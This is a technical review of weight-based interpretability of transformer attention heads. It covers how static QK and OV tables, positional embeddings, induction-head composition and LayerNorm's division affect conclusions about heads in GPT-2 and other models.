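where e_s is the source's raw embedding and u_t is the target's unembedding vector. If they drew the two tokens independently, as their description suggests, the tokens would almost always be different. The average would then cover almost none of the diagonal entries, where copying appears, and even a perfect copying head could score close to zero. The low scores therefore don't tell us whether raw embeddings hide copying in Pythia. Bayat Makou and colleagues don't use them to decide what any head does, so their main conclusions don't depend on this.

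None of these papers reports OV scores for the same heads computed both from raw embeddings and from the first MLP's output. The choice of input would plausibly change which heads seem to copy names or produce successors, but nobody has published a measurement. The reversals measured for L3H0 and L10H7 are both in attention scores.

The missing comparison of three inputs would need only two tables. The OV calculation is linear, so adding the table for W_E to the table for MLP0's output gives the table for their sum. LayerNorm would rescale each column but, apart from its learned offsets, wouldn't change the order of the tokens within it. L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B would be a good place to start, since tests on real text support its role well and the model doesn't tie its embeddings.

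## Previous-token and induction heads

Most of the tables so far give each vocabulary token one fixed vector. No choice of fixed vectors is enough for induction heads, which continue repeated text. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model with such a head is given "a b c a b" and predicts "c". At the first "c", a previous-token head attends one position back and records in the residual stream that the previous token was "b". At the second "b", the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies the "c" there.

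A table of token pairs doesn't include which token came before each one, and an induction head needs that information. If a text contains "b c" and later "d", a second "b" should attend to "c" rather than "d", but if it contains "b d" and later "c", the second "b" should attend to "d". One table can't give both rankings, because its scores for "b" are the same in every text. The head's input therefore has to include what an earlier head wrote. The main previous-token heads in GPT-2 Small seem to depend on earlier heads too.

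### The natural reading of a previous-token head

GPT-2 has 1,024 learned position vectors, one for each position in the longest text it can process. Plotted along their three main directions, they trace the curve that gives the forum post *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* its title. Write p_i for the vector at position i. The natural static reading of a previous-token head uses these vectors as the input on both sides,

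score(i, j) = p_iᵀ W_QK p_j,

and expects each row to peak at j = i − 1.

For some heads, the position vectors are the right input. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines a first-layer head in a small two-layer attention-only model. With only the position vectors as input, the score from position 8 was highest at position 7, and softmax gave that position nearly all the attention. With only token embeddings, the scores were flat except for a higher one for the start token. The position vectors are the right input for this head because no earlier layer has changed them.

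The averaging study below treats L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 as GPT-2 Small's main previous-token heads, and all three come after the first layer. By a loose standard, 69 of the model's 144 heads are previous-token heads, because they give the previous position more attention on average than any other distance. L4H11 is the most precise, with its second most attended distance getting only 1% as much attention as the previous position. The ratio is 18% for L5H6, the next most precise, and 33% for L2H2 and L3H3.

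### Averaging the position vectors

A forum study from August 2023 tested whether these heads need the raw position vectors. It divided GPT-2 Small's position vectors into groups of ten neighbours and replaced each vector with its group's average. All ten positions in a group then had the same vector, so matching p_i with p_{i−1} could no longer single out the previous token. But the attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 hardly changed.

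The model also still copied text in the right order. When the prompt asked it to repeat "apple orange", it assigned more than 99% of the probability to "apple" or a variant, and did the same for "orange" when the prompt reversed the order. Performance began to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100.

The natural reading is therefore wrong, or at least unnecessary, for these three heads. The test doesn't rule out that the heads make some use of raw position vectors, because the averages still indicate roughly where a token is. The evidence is also a comparison of plots, without a summary number over many texts.

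The study explains that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a head that spreads its attention over earlier positions draws on a slightly different set at each step. Its output can therefore indicate position even where the position vectors are identical.

A simplified example shows how this could restore the missing detail. Suppose the averaged position vectors are single numbers: 0 for positions 0 to 9, 1 for positions 10 to 19, and so on. A head that averages the last ten positions writes 0.1 at position 10, 0.2 at position 11 and 1.0 at position 19, so positions 10 to 19 are distinguishable again.

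GPT-2 Small has plenty of heads with broad attention. *positional kernels of attention heads*, which separates the effect of position on attention from the effect of content, found that only three of the twelve heads in layer 0 (L0H3, L0H4 and L0H7) attend mainly to nearby tokens. In seven of the others, attention fades slowly with distance, and in the remaining two it is almost even. In the averaging study, a quick look at plots for every head suggested that averaging mattered for L0H4 and L0H7 but made little difference to most others. If so, the broad heads would still work after averaging and could supply the missing detail, though neither study shows that they do.

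In a second experiment, the forum study left the position vectors unchanged but prevented every fifth position from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's pattern, so L4H11 must depend on the output of attention in earlier layers. But the restriction also applied to L2H2 and L3H3, so the result doesn't distinguish the contribution of the broad heads from that of earlier previous-token heads.

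### Extended positional embeddings

If the raw position vectors are the wrong input, a static analysis needs a replacement. The forum study proposes extended positional embeddings, which are the part of the residual stream at a given layer that depends on position. To isolate them:

1. Run the model on one token, such as "hello", repeated 1,024 times.
2. Record the residual stream at every position just before the chosen layer.
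3. Subtract the average over all positions, which removes what "hello" contributes everywhere.

Before layer 0, this returns the raw position vectors minus their average. At later layers, the result differs from those vectors but hardly depends on which token fills the prompt.

The extended embeddings at layer 2 also form a helix, in nearly the same three-dimensional subspace as the original one. The angles between the two subspaces are 8, 9 and 10 degrees, and all three would be 0 if the subspaces coincided. The helices themselves differ, so p_40 lies almost in the right subspace for layer 2 but is the wrong point to represent position 40 there.

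Averaging the extended embeddings in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damaged its attention pattern, although averaging the raw vectors had not. The same operation just before L4H11 did little damage. So for L2H2, the conclusion about whether fine positional detail matters reverses depending on which vectors the researcher averages. The study measured this in the running model and didn't compare QK tables built from the two sets of vectors. We expect the reading from weights alone to change as well, but we haven't seen that comparison.

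The repeated prompts are also unlike ordinary text, because each one repeats a single token. Heads that respond to repeated tokens may behave unusually and leave traces in the extended embeddings. *positional kernels of attention heads* avoids this by averaging each head's keys at each position over about 500 samples of OpenWebText. This method assumes that the average content is the same at every position. According to the paper, that assumption probably holds less well in later layers, where the model may track, for example, which sentence it is in.

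### How the early heads find the previous token

The forum study next looked at L2H2's attention scores before the model blocks attention to future tokens. Near the current token, scores rise with position, except for a sharp drop at the current token itself. The previous token therefore has the highest score once future tokens are blocked.

The query points along the tangent of the helix, not directly at the target position as the natural reading assumes. A query pointing at the target would give neighbouring positions almost the same score, because they lie on a smooth curve. On a circle of radius 1 with positions 0.01 radians apart, the target would score 1 and its neighbours 0.99995. With a query along the tangent, the score rises by about 0.01 from each position to the next, so the gap is 200 times larger. The study argues that this makes the heads more robust to token information that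 leaks into the directions encoding position.

The current token gets a low score because of its identity, in a cruder version of how L1H5 avoids identical tokens. The previous-token pattern should therefore be disrupted when the same token appears twice in a row, because the previous token then matches the current one and should also get a low score. The study found irregularities in the pattern at such repeats, including in L4H11.

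L4H11's scores peak at the previous token rather than dipping at the current one. The study concludes that this head gathers signals from the earlier, less precise heads L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7, all of which show the dip. This would explain why averaging the extended embeddings just before L4H11 has so little effect, since the earlier heads have already used the fine positional detail by then.

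Those signals could take the form of token identities. If an earlier head has recorded at "went" that the preceding token was a name, L4H11 can attend to a nearby name. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which divides weight matrices into learned components, gives an example from a prompt where "went" follows "John". A query component labelled "follow a name" and a key component labelled "name" both contributed strongly to L4H11's attention from "went" to "John". Removing these and a few other components suppressed the previous-token pattern. This evidence comes from only one prompt, and two of the other removed components are active on so much text that they have no clear meaning.

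### Has anyone confirmed it?

Nobody seems to have repeated the averaging test, so the account rests on one forum study of one model, though several later studies of GPT-2 Small support parts of it.

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied prompts in which the model abbreviates a three-word name. Attention head L8H11 attends to the initial of the word it needs next. Exchanging the position vectors of the first and third initials barely changed its attention. Earlier heads tend to pay less attention to the start token as a text goes on, and exchanging the amounts they paid from those two positions had a larger effect. Making both exchanges together switched the average prediction for the first letter to the third word's initial. As in the forum study, a later head gets its positional information mainly from earlier attention. But L8H11 isn't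 a previous-token head, and only exchanges between the first and third words had much effect.

The strongest numbers concern a different behaviour, the default attention that many heads give to the first position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, define an effective positional encoding for each position,

EPE_i = p_i + MLP0(p_i),

the positional counterpart of W_E plus the MLP0 output. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. After the researchers exchanged the EPE directions of the first two positions in MLP0's output, the figure fell to 3.5%. After the same exchange with raw position vectors, it was still 55.7%.

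However, the size of each exchange depends on how much of MLP0's output lies along the vector involved. If little of the output lies along the raw position vector, the second exchange was small and should have had little effect anyway. Replacing the first position vector with the second before the model runs reduced the attention to 1.7%, so the raw vector matters as the source of the signal, but the later heads use the version that MLP0 has transformed.

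MLP0 alone can't explain the averaging test because it processes each position separately. It would give the same output at two positions with the same token and the same averaged position vector, unless an attention head had already written something different to each. The forum study attributes the extended embeddings to early attention heads, and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also describes GPT-2's layer-1 heads as re-encoding the attending token's position. Together with the results of Ran-Milo and colleagues, this suggests that attention heads and MLP0 both contribute to the helix at layer 2.

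Evidence from weights alone is harder to interpret. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found that heads in layers 1 and 2 read the directions of the raw position vectors more than chance, while almost all other heads avoid them. This need not contradict the averaging result for L2H2, because the original and extended embeddings occupy nearly the same subspace, and a measure of which directions a head reads can hardly distinguish them. The avoidance in layer 4 fits the account of L4H11, but the avoidance in layer 3 fits less well with the claim that L3H3 relies on a helix in that same subspace. However, Wang reports the pattern by layer, so L3H3 could be an exception.

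### The shifted key of an induction head

Elhage and colleagues explain induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. An earlier head can affect a later head's query, key or value, which they call Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. Induction heads depend mainly on K-composition.

Suppose a first-layer head attends entirely to the previous token, and call its OV matrix W_prev. Leaving out position vectors, LayerNorm and other heads, the residual stream at position j becomes

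x_j = e_j + W_prev e_{j−1},

where e_j is the raw embedding of the token at j. If the query comes from the current token's embedding e_i, the induction head's score splits into two parts:

e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK W_prev e_{j−1}.

The first part is the ordinary table with raw embeddings on both sides. It compares the current token with the token at position j, which isn't the match that an induction head makes. The second compares the current token with the one before position j. Its table,

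W_Eᵀ W_QK W_prev W_E,

still has a row and a column for every vocabulary token, but now each column stands for the preceding token. If the head does induction, the high scores should lie on the diagonal of this table.

Elhage and colleagues found that the eigenvalue score for this second table was strongly positive for every induction head in their model, as were the OV scores. They had selected the heads for their unusually strong K-composition, but this could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues, so the result supports their explanation. They don't give scores for the table with raw embeddings on both sides. The argument about "b c" and "b d" shows that this table can't describe induction, but we don't know whether it would look random or suggest some other function.

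The mechanism in their model was also more complicated than they first reported. A software bug had hidden some of the composition between heads, and the corrected calculation showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. These two heads' keys may therefore contain information about more than the preceding token.

A failure in the other two-layer model is consistent with a shifted key. When a random pair of tokens appeared at positions 1 and 2 and the first token appeared again later, the model gave the second an average probability of 0.055. When the pair began at position 0, that probability fell to 0.0000072. Based on position vectors alone, this model's previous-token head can't attend from position 1 back to position 0, so the key may never receive the first token's identity. The post leaves the cause open because position 0 probably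 always held a start token in training.

### Evidence from larger models

In GPT-2 Small, Wang's comparison of weights identifies L4H11 as the strongest source of K-composition for all five induction heads. The averaging study tested this connection in the running model. The prompt gave several examples of repeated strings, then began repeating "ninja turtle pirate" and stopped after the second "ninja". Normally the model predicted "turtle" next with 99% probability. The researcher changed L4H11's attention so that it would mark "pirate", not "turtle", as the word after "ninja", and doubled the head's output. The model then predicted "pirate" with 65% probability and "turtle" with 26%.

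Without the doubling, little changed, possibly because the induction heads also use the records of other previous-token heads, which still pointed to "turtle". If so, a table built from L4H11's OV matrix alone would be incomplete, and the key should include a term for each contributing head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found that the previous-token heads in its own model write largely to different subspaces, so one head's output may be a poor substitute for another's.

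A static test in GPT-2 Small would pass MLP0's output for each token through L4H11's OV matrix, use the results as keys for an induction head, and calculate the diagonal rank. Comparing this rank with the one obtained when MLP0's output is used directly as the key would show how much the shift matters. McDougall and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for L3H0 and L10H7.

Outside GPT-2, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled eight or nine previous-token heads in each of three models with a billion or more weights, and measured how often the models continued repeated random sequences correctly:

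| Model | Normal | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The results are in the expected direction, but accuracy was very low even with no heads disabled. In OLMoE, disabling random heads also removed most of that accuracy, so only the Pythia comparison is clear.

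Composition can also work mainly through the query and value. Adhikari trained a second model, with two layers of one head each, to name the person a sequence mentions only once. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's query reduced accuracy by about 100%, compared with 93% for the value and only 27% for the key. The task isn't induction, but the result shows that researchers can't assume only the key needs input from earlier heads.

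### When every query has the same embedding

In an ordinary induction head, the raw embedding can at least supply the query, because the current token is visible. This isn't possible in masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions using the words on both sides. Every masked position has the same token embedding, so a table built from raw embeddings has a single row for all of them. That row would rank the candidate tokens in the same order at every masked position, whatever the surrounding text.

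Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained attention-only models of this kind with one, two or three layers. They tested them on 256 random tokens followed by an exact copy, with some tokens masked. The score was the gain in the log probability of the right token compared with text that didn't repeat. One-layer models scored close to zero, while two- and three-layer models learned to copy the answer from either an earlier or a later passage.

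To see what the induction heads use, the researchers removed LayerNorm from six models with two or three layers, then briefly retrained them to recover their performance. The residual stream was then an exact sum of token embeddings, position vectors and head outputs, so they could split each attention score into one term for each pair of query and key components. In layer 0, one head attends mainly to the token before the gap and another to the token after it. Each induction head in layer 1 relies mainly on one of these two heads.

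In every selected induction head, the largest term came from the same layer-0 neighbour head supplying both the query and the key, and it contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score. Every other term, including the one with token embeddings on both sides, stayed below 2.4. These heads therefore use Q-composition as well as K-composition, comparing what is next to the gap with what is next to the possible answer.

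The figures are contributions to the score for the correct position alone, so they don't show whether a term affects attention. A term that was equally large at every position would have no effect. Disabling heads in the running models provides that evidence. The six models had copying scores between 3.5 and 4.9. Removing the main previous-token head reduced the score by 2.1 to 3.3, and removing the main next-token head reduced it by 1.6 to 3.3.

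Catruna and Radoi also created conflicting sentences where the word before the gap supported one answer and the word after it supported another. The models gave the two answers almost equal probability. Disabling the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the answer supported by the following word, and disabling the next-token head did the opposite.

The OV table uses raw embeddings. In a representative induction head, attending to a token tended to raise that token's own logit, and about one token in five in the full vocabulary ranked first in its own column. A raw embedding can therefore work as the value input even where it fails for the query and the key. However, the models have no MLPs, so the token's embedding reaches layer 1 without the kind of re-encoding that MLP0 performs in GPT-2.

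## Layer normalization in GPT-2's first attention layer

Catruna and Radoi removed LayerNorm from their models to split attention scores into exact terms. In GPT-2's first attention layer, an exact split is possible even with LayerNorm in place, because each head's input is the token embedding plus the position vector. Since these vectors are known, the only choice left is whether to normalize them before building a table from them. Some static analyses skip normalization, which can change which token a head seems to attend to most.

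### What folds into the weights

Every part of LayerNorm except the division can move into the neighbouring weights. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the matrix

C = I − (1/d) 1 1ᵀ,

where d is the number of entries and 1 is a vector of ones. The learned scales γ also act as a matrix, diag(γ), which has them on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If W and b are the weights and bias that produce a query, key or value, β is the learned offset and σ(x) is the standard deviation of the entries of x, then

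W LN(x) + b = W̃ x / σ(x) + b̃, where W̃ = W diag(γ) C and b̃ = W β + b.

Researchers call this folding, and it is exact. The new weights act directly on the residual stream, and the only LayerNorm step left is the division by σ(x).

No fixed matrix can absorb layer normalization's division by the standard deviation σ(x). Doubling x doubles Mx for any matrix M, but it leaves x / σ(x) unchanged because σ(x) doubles too.

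Whether the folding happens automatically depends on the software. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes that version 3.0.0 of TransformerLens, released in April 2026, replaced the library's main class with one that keeps a model's original weights unless the user asks for the older processing. A table built with the new default can therefore differ from one built with folded weights, even for the same head and embeddings.

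Comparing the contributions of earlier components at a single position doesn't require dividing by σ(x). Wang points out that σ(x) is a single number per position, so the division rescales everything those components have written there by the same factor and can't change which one contributes most to what a given head reads there. But an attention head also compares different positions, and each has its own σ(x), so the division can affect those comparisons.

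### Why OV tables mostly survive

Dar and colleagues left out LayerNorm and biases when they rewrote GPT-2's weights in terms of vocabulary items, arguing that normalization changes only a vector's magnitude and not its direction. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, drops LayerNorm's division step for the same reason but folds in the learned scales and the centring. The argument is correct for the division but doesn't cover the learned scales, which multiply different entries by different numbers and so can change a vector's direction.

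For an OV table, direction is most of what matters. If a head attends entirely to token j, and we leave out the biases, its effect on the logits is

W_U W̃_OV x_j / σ_j,

where W̃_OV = W_O W̃_V. The division multiplies the whole column for token j by one positive number. It can't turn promotion into suppression, and it can't change which token the head promotes most. Diagonal ranks and top-k hit rates stay the same. Including the value bias complicates this, because the bias adds the same vector to every column and LayerNorm doesn't rescale it.

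However, anything that combines columns can change. Suppose a head gives half its attention to each of two tokens, whose effects on some logit before division are +3 and −2. The head's total effect is 1.5 − 1 = +0.5. If the divisors are 2 and 1, the total becomes 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so the head lowers that logit instead of raising it.

The eigenvalue copying score also combines columns. If a two-token table has the first token raising its own logit by 3, the second lowering its own by 2, and neither affecting the other, the eigenvalues are 3 and −2, and the score is 1/5, or 0.2. Dividing the first column by 2 and the second by 1 changes the eigenvalues to 1.5 and −2, and the score to −0.14. A researcher could therefore describe the same head as slightly copying or slightly suppressing, although the order of the entries within each column is unchanged.

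The final LayerNorm adds a second division, just before the unembedding. Researchers often estimate a head's direct effect by holding this divisor fixed, but removing the head's output would also change the divisor. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the two calculations for every head in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct next token. The fixed-divisor estimate had an average error equal to 49% of the average size of the true effect, so the exact size of a head's direct effect calls for caution even when the OV table orders the tokens correctly.

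### How the division changes which key wins

Let σ_i be the divisor at the attending position and σ_j the divisor at the position it might attend to. Multiplying the query by the key gives four terms. The two that contain the key bias are the same for every j, and softmax ignores anything added equally to a whole row, so the key bias has no effect on attention. The rest is

score(i, j) = R(i, j) / σ_j,

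R(i, j) = x_iᵀ W̃_QK x_j / σ_i + b̃_Qᵀ W̃_K x_j,

where W̃_QK = W̃_Qᵀ W̃_K. Call R the raw score. Each key's raw score has its own divisor, so the order can change:

| Raw scores of two keys | Their divisors | Final scores | Does the winner change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 and 2 | Yes |
| 3 and 2 | 1.2 and 1 | 2.5 and 2 | No |
| −6 and −4 | 3 and 1 | −2 and −4 | Yes |
| 3 and −2 | any | positive and negative | No |

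A large divisor moves a key's raw score closer to zero, which lowers a positive score and raises a negative one. Two positive scores swap order only if the ratio of their divisors is larger than the ratio of the scores, so divisors that differ by 10% can swap only scores that are within 10% of each other.

Adding a constant to every raw score in a row can also change which key scores highest. Softmax alone would ignore the constant, but here the scores are first divided by different numbers. For example, raw scores of −6 and −4 divided by 3 and 1 become −2 and −4, so the first key scores higher. Adding 10 to both raw scores gives 4 and 6, which become 1.33 and 6 after the same division, so the second key scores higher. Subtracting a row's average from a raw QK table before the division can therefore change the result.

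The query's divisor matters less. Without a query bias, it would rescale the whole row of scores, making attention more or less concentrated without changing the order of the keys. With a query bias, it also sets how much the comparison between the two inputs counts relative to the bias, so it can change the order too.

Without layer normalization's rescaling, some keys might never receive the highest attention score. A key halfway between two others always scores the average of their scores, so it can't score higher than both. For example, a query of (1, 1) gives the keys (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) the same score of 2. If we rescale all three keys to length 1, the scores are 1, 1 and 1.41, and the middle key scores highest. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, trained a tiny four-layer language model with eight-entry vectors.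 Between 32% and 51% of the keys in each layer could never receive the highest score without the scaling, but every key could with it. They expect the problem to matter less in larger models, because a vector is less likely to lie among the others when there are more dimensions.

### Six terms in each attention score

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, applied this to the first attention layer of GPT-2 Small. Let e be a token's embedding and p its position vector. Replacing x with e + p splits every attention score into six terms:

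| Term | What it depends on | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| e_iᵀ W̃_QK e_j / (σ_i σ_j) | Both tokens | Some heads favour likely preceding tokens, others identical ones |
| p_iᵀ W̃_QK p_j / (σ_i σ_j) | Both positions | A wave that is high near the current position |
| p_iᵀ W̃_QK e_j / (σ_i σ_j) | Current position and earlier token | Small contribution |
| e_iᵀ W̃_QK p_j / (σ_i σ_j) | Current token and earlier position | Small contribution |
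| b̃_Qᵀ W̃_K e_j / σ_j | Earlier token only | Follows token frequency in several heads |
| b̃_Qᵀ W̃_K p_j / σ_j | Earlier position only | Mostly rises towards recent positions |

A term's contribution was measured by how much the attention pattern changed when the term was subtracted from the scores. The two terms that mix a token with a position contributed least.

The split is exact, but the terms aren't completely separate, because the divisor σ_j is the standard deviation of e_j + p_j. Even the term for two tokens therefore depends slightly on their positions. In GPT-2 Small, the variance of e_j + p_j is close to the variance of e_j plus the variance of p_j, since the average covariance between token and position vectors is 46 times smaller than the average variance of a token embedding.

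### Which heads rejoin word pieces

GPT-2's tokenizer splits "sapiens" into " sap" and "iens", but later layers need to treat the pieces as one word. Researchers call the process of rejoining them detokenization. An attention head could help by attending from "iens" to " sap".

Kamoda and colleagues looked for this in the term for two tokens. When the current token is "iens", L0H7 gives its highest score in the whole vocabulary to " sap" and its second highest to "Al", as in "Aliens". It also links tokens that are whole words. " Albert" scores highest when the current token is " Einstein", and " North" scores highest when it is " Korea".

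To test every head, they took each token in turn as the current one, scored all 50,257 possible earlier tokens, and compared the scores with how often each pair occurs in OpenWebText. They measured this with AUROC, which is roughly the probability that a token that comes before the current one in the data scores higher than a token that doesn't. It would be 0.5 if the scores were unrelated to the pairs.

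| Head | AUROC | Head | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H7 | 0.88 | L0H10 | 0.62 |
| L0H11 | 0.81 | L0H2 | 0.55 |
| L0H6 | 0.79 | L0H8 | 0.44 |
| L0H0 | 0.73 | L0H1 | 0.40 |
| L0H4 | 0.69 | L0H9 | 0.40 |
| L0H3 | 0.63 | L0H5 | 0.29 |

L0H1 scores low, as we would expect of a duplicate token head, and its table has a clear diagonal. L0H5 scores furthest below 0.5, so it tends to rank common predecessors below other tokens. We can't tell from the AUROC what it attends to instead.

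A high AUROC shows that a head favours tokens that often come just before the current one. It isn't specific to word pieces either, because the pair counts include ordinary neighbours such as "of the". Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that a detokenization head should favour preceding tokens only when a word has been split, and they leave open how the model would switch the behaviour off for single-token words.

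The plots show the token tables both with and without LayerNorm, but the reported AUROCs cover only the normalized version. We therefore can't say that ignoring LayerNorm would change which heads appear to rejoin words. I expect the gap between L0H7 and L0H5 to remain without LayerNorm because it is so large, but the ranks of individual tokens could change.

### Rare tokens have larger divisors

Rare tokens are the most likely to change rank when LayerNorm is applied. In GPT-2 Small, the variance of a token's embedding has a correlation of −0.63 with the token's frequency, so LayerNorm tends to divide rarer tokens' embeddings by larger numbers. Without LayerNorm, a list of the largest entries in a W_E table will contain too many rare tokens. Dar and colleagues' argument about direction doesn't solve this problem, because a ranking of different tokens depends on their vectors' lengths. The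 link with frequency may not hold in other models, since it was mostly reversed in the tied OLMo-1B.

LayerNorm makes the lengths almost equal, an effect McDougall and colleagues imitated by scaling the inputs for L10H7 and L3H0. But some information about frequency remains. The fifth of the six terms in the table adds an amount that depends only on the earlier token, not the current one. After normalization, this term still correlates with frequency (−0.68 in L0H7 and −0.31 in L0H1), so both heads tend to favour rarer tokens. This makes sense for L0H7, since finding the other half of a word matters more for a rare word piece than for "the".

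Part of that correlation could come from the division. If the undivided term is negative for most tokens, the larger divisors of rare tokens bring their values up towards zero, which strengthens the preference for them. If the term is mostly positive, division weakens that preference. Comparing the correlations before and after division would show whether the division contributes.

### The preference for nearby tokens

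The two terms that depend only on position both favour recent tokens. The query-bias term rises almost steadily with position in L0H1 and L0H7, and a head can't attend to later tokens, so the highest available scores are close to the current position. The other term is a wave that is also high near the current position. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied softmax, nearly all the attention went to the last few positions, and the wave almost disappeared.

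On OpenWebText, L0H7's average attention at position 500 closely followed the curve predicted from its weights. L0H1 instead attended mostly to the current token. Its scores for pairs of tokens range from −47 to 127, while its scores for pairs of positions vary by only about 40, so a match between identical tokens easily outweighs the preference for nearby ones. The position terms therefore describe L0H7 well but would be misleading on their own for L0H1.

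This preference should remain even if a researcher ignores the division. The variance of GPT-2's position vectors is nearly constant except at the two ends of the context, so the divisor depends little on position across most of the context. The divisor also varies by token, but Kamoda and colleagues found the same overall pattern in the term for two positions whether they used the smallest, average or largest divisor in the vocabulary.

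### Why the first token scores so highly

LayerNorm's division can reverse the conclusion about the first position. The first position vector has an exceptionally high variance, so any key at that position is divided by a large number. Kamoda and colleagues found that the raw score there is negative. As in the example with −6 and −4, a large divisor brings a negative score closer to zero, so the first position can then score higher than positions whose raw scores were above its own. Someone who left LayerNorm out would conclude that the head attends little to the first token, when the token's position gives it an unusually high score.

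Kamoda and colleagues compare this to an "if-then" rule that raises the score if the key is at the first position. The same divisor shrinks the token information in the key, so a head should be less sensitive to which token comes first.

The reversal appears in scores calculated from the weights, and a high score doesn't guarantee much attention. At position 500, nearby tokens score even higher in L0H1 and L0H7, so the first token gets little attention after softmax. The effect should matter more in short texts, where the preference for recent tokens has built up less. A direct test would give the first position an ordinary divisor when the first layer computes its keys, leave everything else unchanged, and measure attention in the running model.

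The last position vector has an unusually low variance. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that it may simply be undertrained, because training never required GPT-2 to predict what follows the last position.

### Later layers and models without LayerNorm

The explanation for the first layer doesn't extend to later heads' strong default attention to the first position. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that this attention depends on the query bias, the key weights and the position signal from MLP0. Setting the query bias to zero reduced average attention to the first position from 56% to 25%. Most of the relevant signal is in three of the 768 entries. Zeroing the key weights for those three entries reduced the attention to 37%, while zeroing them for three random entries had no effect.

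They also found that the position part of the key points towards the query bias at the first position and away from it at all others, so its contribution to the raw score is positive at the first position and negative elsewhere. No choice of divisors can reverse that order. Unlike in the first layer, the first position would therefore score highest on this term even without the division.

Models retrained without LayerNorm provide a partial test of whether large divisors cause most of the attention to the first token. Baroni and colleagues replaced each σ(x) with a constant, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned GPT-2 models to adapt. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first position grows to a length of about 3,600, while in the retrained model it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of heads in which the first token attracted at least 30% of the attention fell from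 55.3% to 45.3%, a much smaller drop than we would expect if large divisors caused most of that attention.

This result agrees with the evidence from later layers but provides little evidence about the first layer, which contains only a small fraction of the heads. Retraining also changes the other weights, so the new model may attend to the first token for different reasons.

GPT-2 can be fine-tuned to work well without LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation, but this doesn't justify leaving the division out of an analysis of the original weights. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm to predict text almost as well as a comparable model with it. Replacing all the divisors with constants at once damaged the model so badly that fine-tuning couldn't repair it. The successful method replaced them gradually and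 used a separate constant for the first position, where the standard deviation is much larger, until the model no longer needed it.

Heimersheim also noticed that the value calculation was more sensitive to a fixed divisor than the query and key calculations, even though the division can reorder keys but not the outputs of a single source token. A plausible reason is that many heads attend heavily to the first position by default. With an ordinary divisor, the long vector there would produce a very large value, which these heads would add to the residual stream at almost every position.

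## Reading the weight matrix with no input, or with learned features as input

The readings so far all begin with a set of input vectors. A researcher can also describe a head's matrix without any input, by its size, its strongest directions or its overlap with other heads' matrices. These descriptions use no tokens or text, but each still involves a choice about how much to count every direction in the residual stream, and the right choice depends on which vectors the head receives.

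### What the size of a matrix assumes

Suppose a head's OV matrix W acts on an input x. The squared length of the output is

|Wx|² = xᵀ Wᵀ W x = tr(W x xᵀ Wᵀ),

where tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. W is fixed, so averaging over all the inputs changes only the middle part:

average of |Wx|² = tr(W S Wᵀ), where S = average of x xᵀ.

S is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. Its diagonal entries are the average squares of the input coordinates, and its off-diagonal entries are the average products of pairs of coordinates.

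The Frobenius norm, the usual measure of a matrix's size, is the square root of tr(W Wᵀ), which is the same formula with S set to the identity. The norm therefore reflects the typical size of the head's output only if the inputs are equally large in every direction.

For example, let W = diag(3, 1), so the head triples the first entry of its input and leaves the second unchanged. The first direction contributes 9 to the plain squared norm and the second contributes 1. If the inputs are small in the first direction and large in the second, with S = diag(0.1, 4), the contributions to the average squared output are 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 and 1 × 4 = 4. The second direction then accounts for 82% of the total, compared with 10% under the plain norm.

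Real inputs can be even more uneven. The shared offset in GPT-Neo's token embeddings accounts for about 93% of their average squared length. If S were proportional to the identity, each of the 768 directions would account for about 0.13%.

Whether to count such an offset depends on the question. S includes it because it affects how much the head writes. The covariance matrix, which is S calculated after subtracting the average input, excludes it and measures only how the output varies across inputs.

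### Strong directions that the data may not use

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pairs of directions. In an OV matrix, each pair has a direction the head reads and a direction it writes, and the singular value σ is the amplification from the first to the second. *From Weights to Concepts* ranks each head's pairs by singular value and describes the result as the most significant features the head is "capable of" extracting. The words "capable of" are important because singular values don't depend on the data. In the example above, the top pair has σ = 3 however little the data extend along the direction the head reads.

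For QK matrices, *SVD-Attention* (2026) adjusts the ranking with a small sample of real inputs. Each singular value gets the importance score

σ √(v_q v_k),

where v_q and v_k are the variances of the inputs along the query direction and the key direction. The key variance belongs there because softmax ignores any direction along which all the keys extend equally far.

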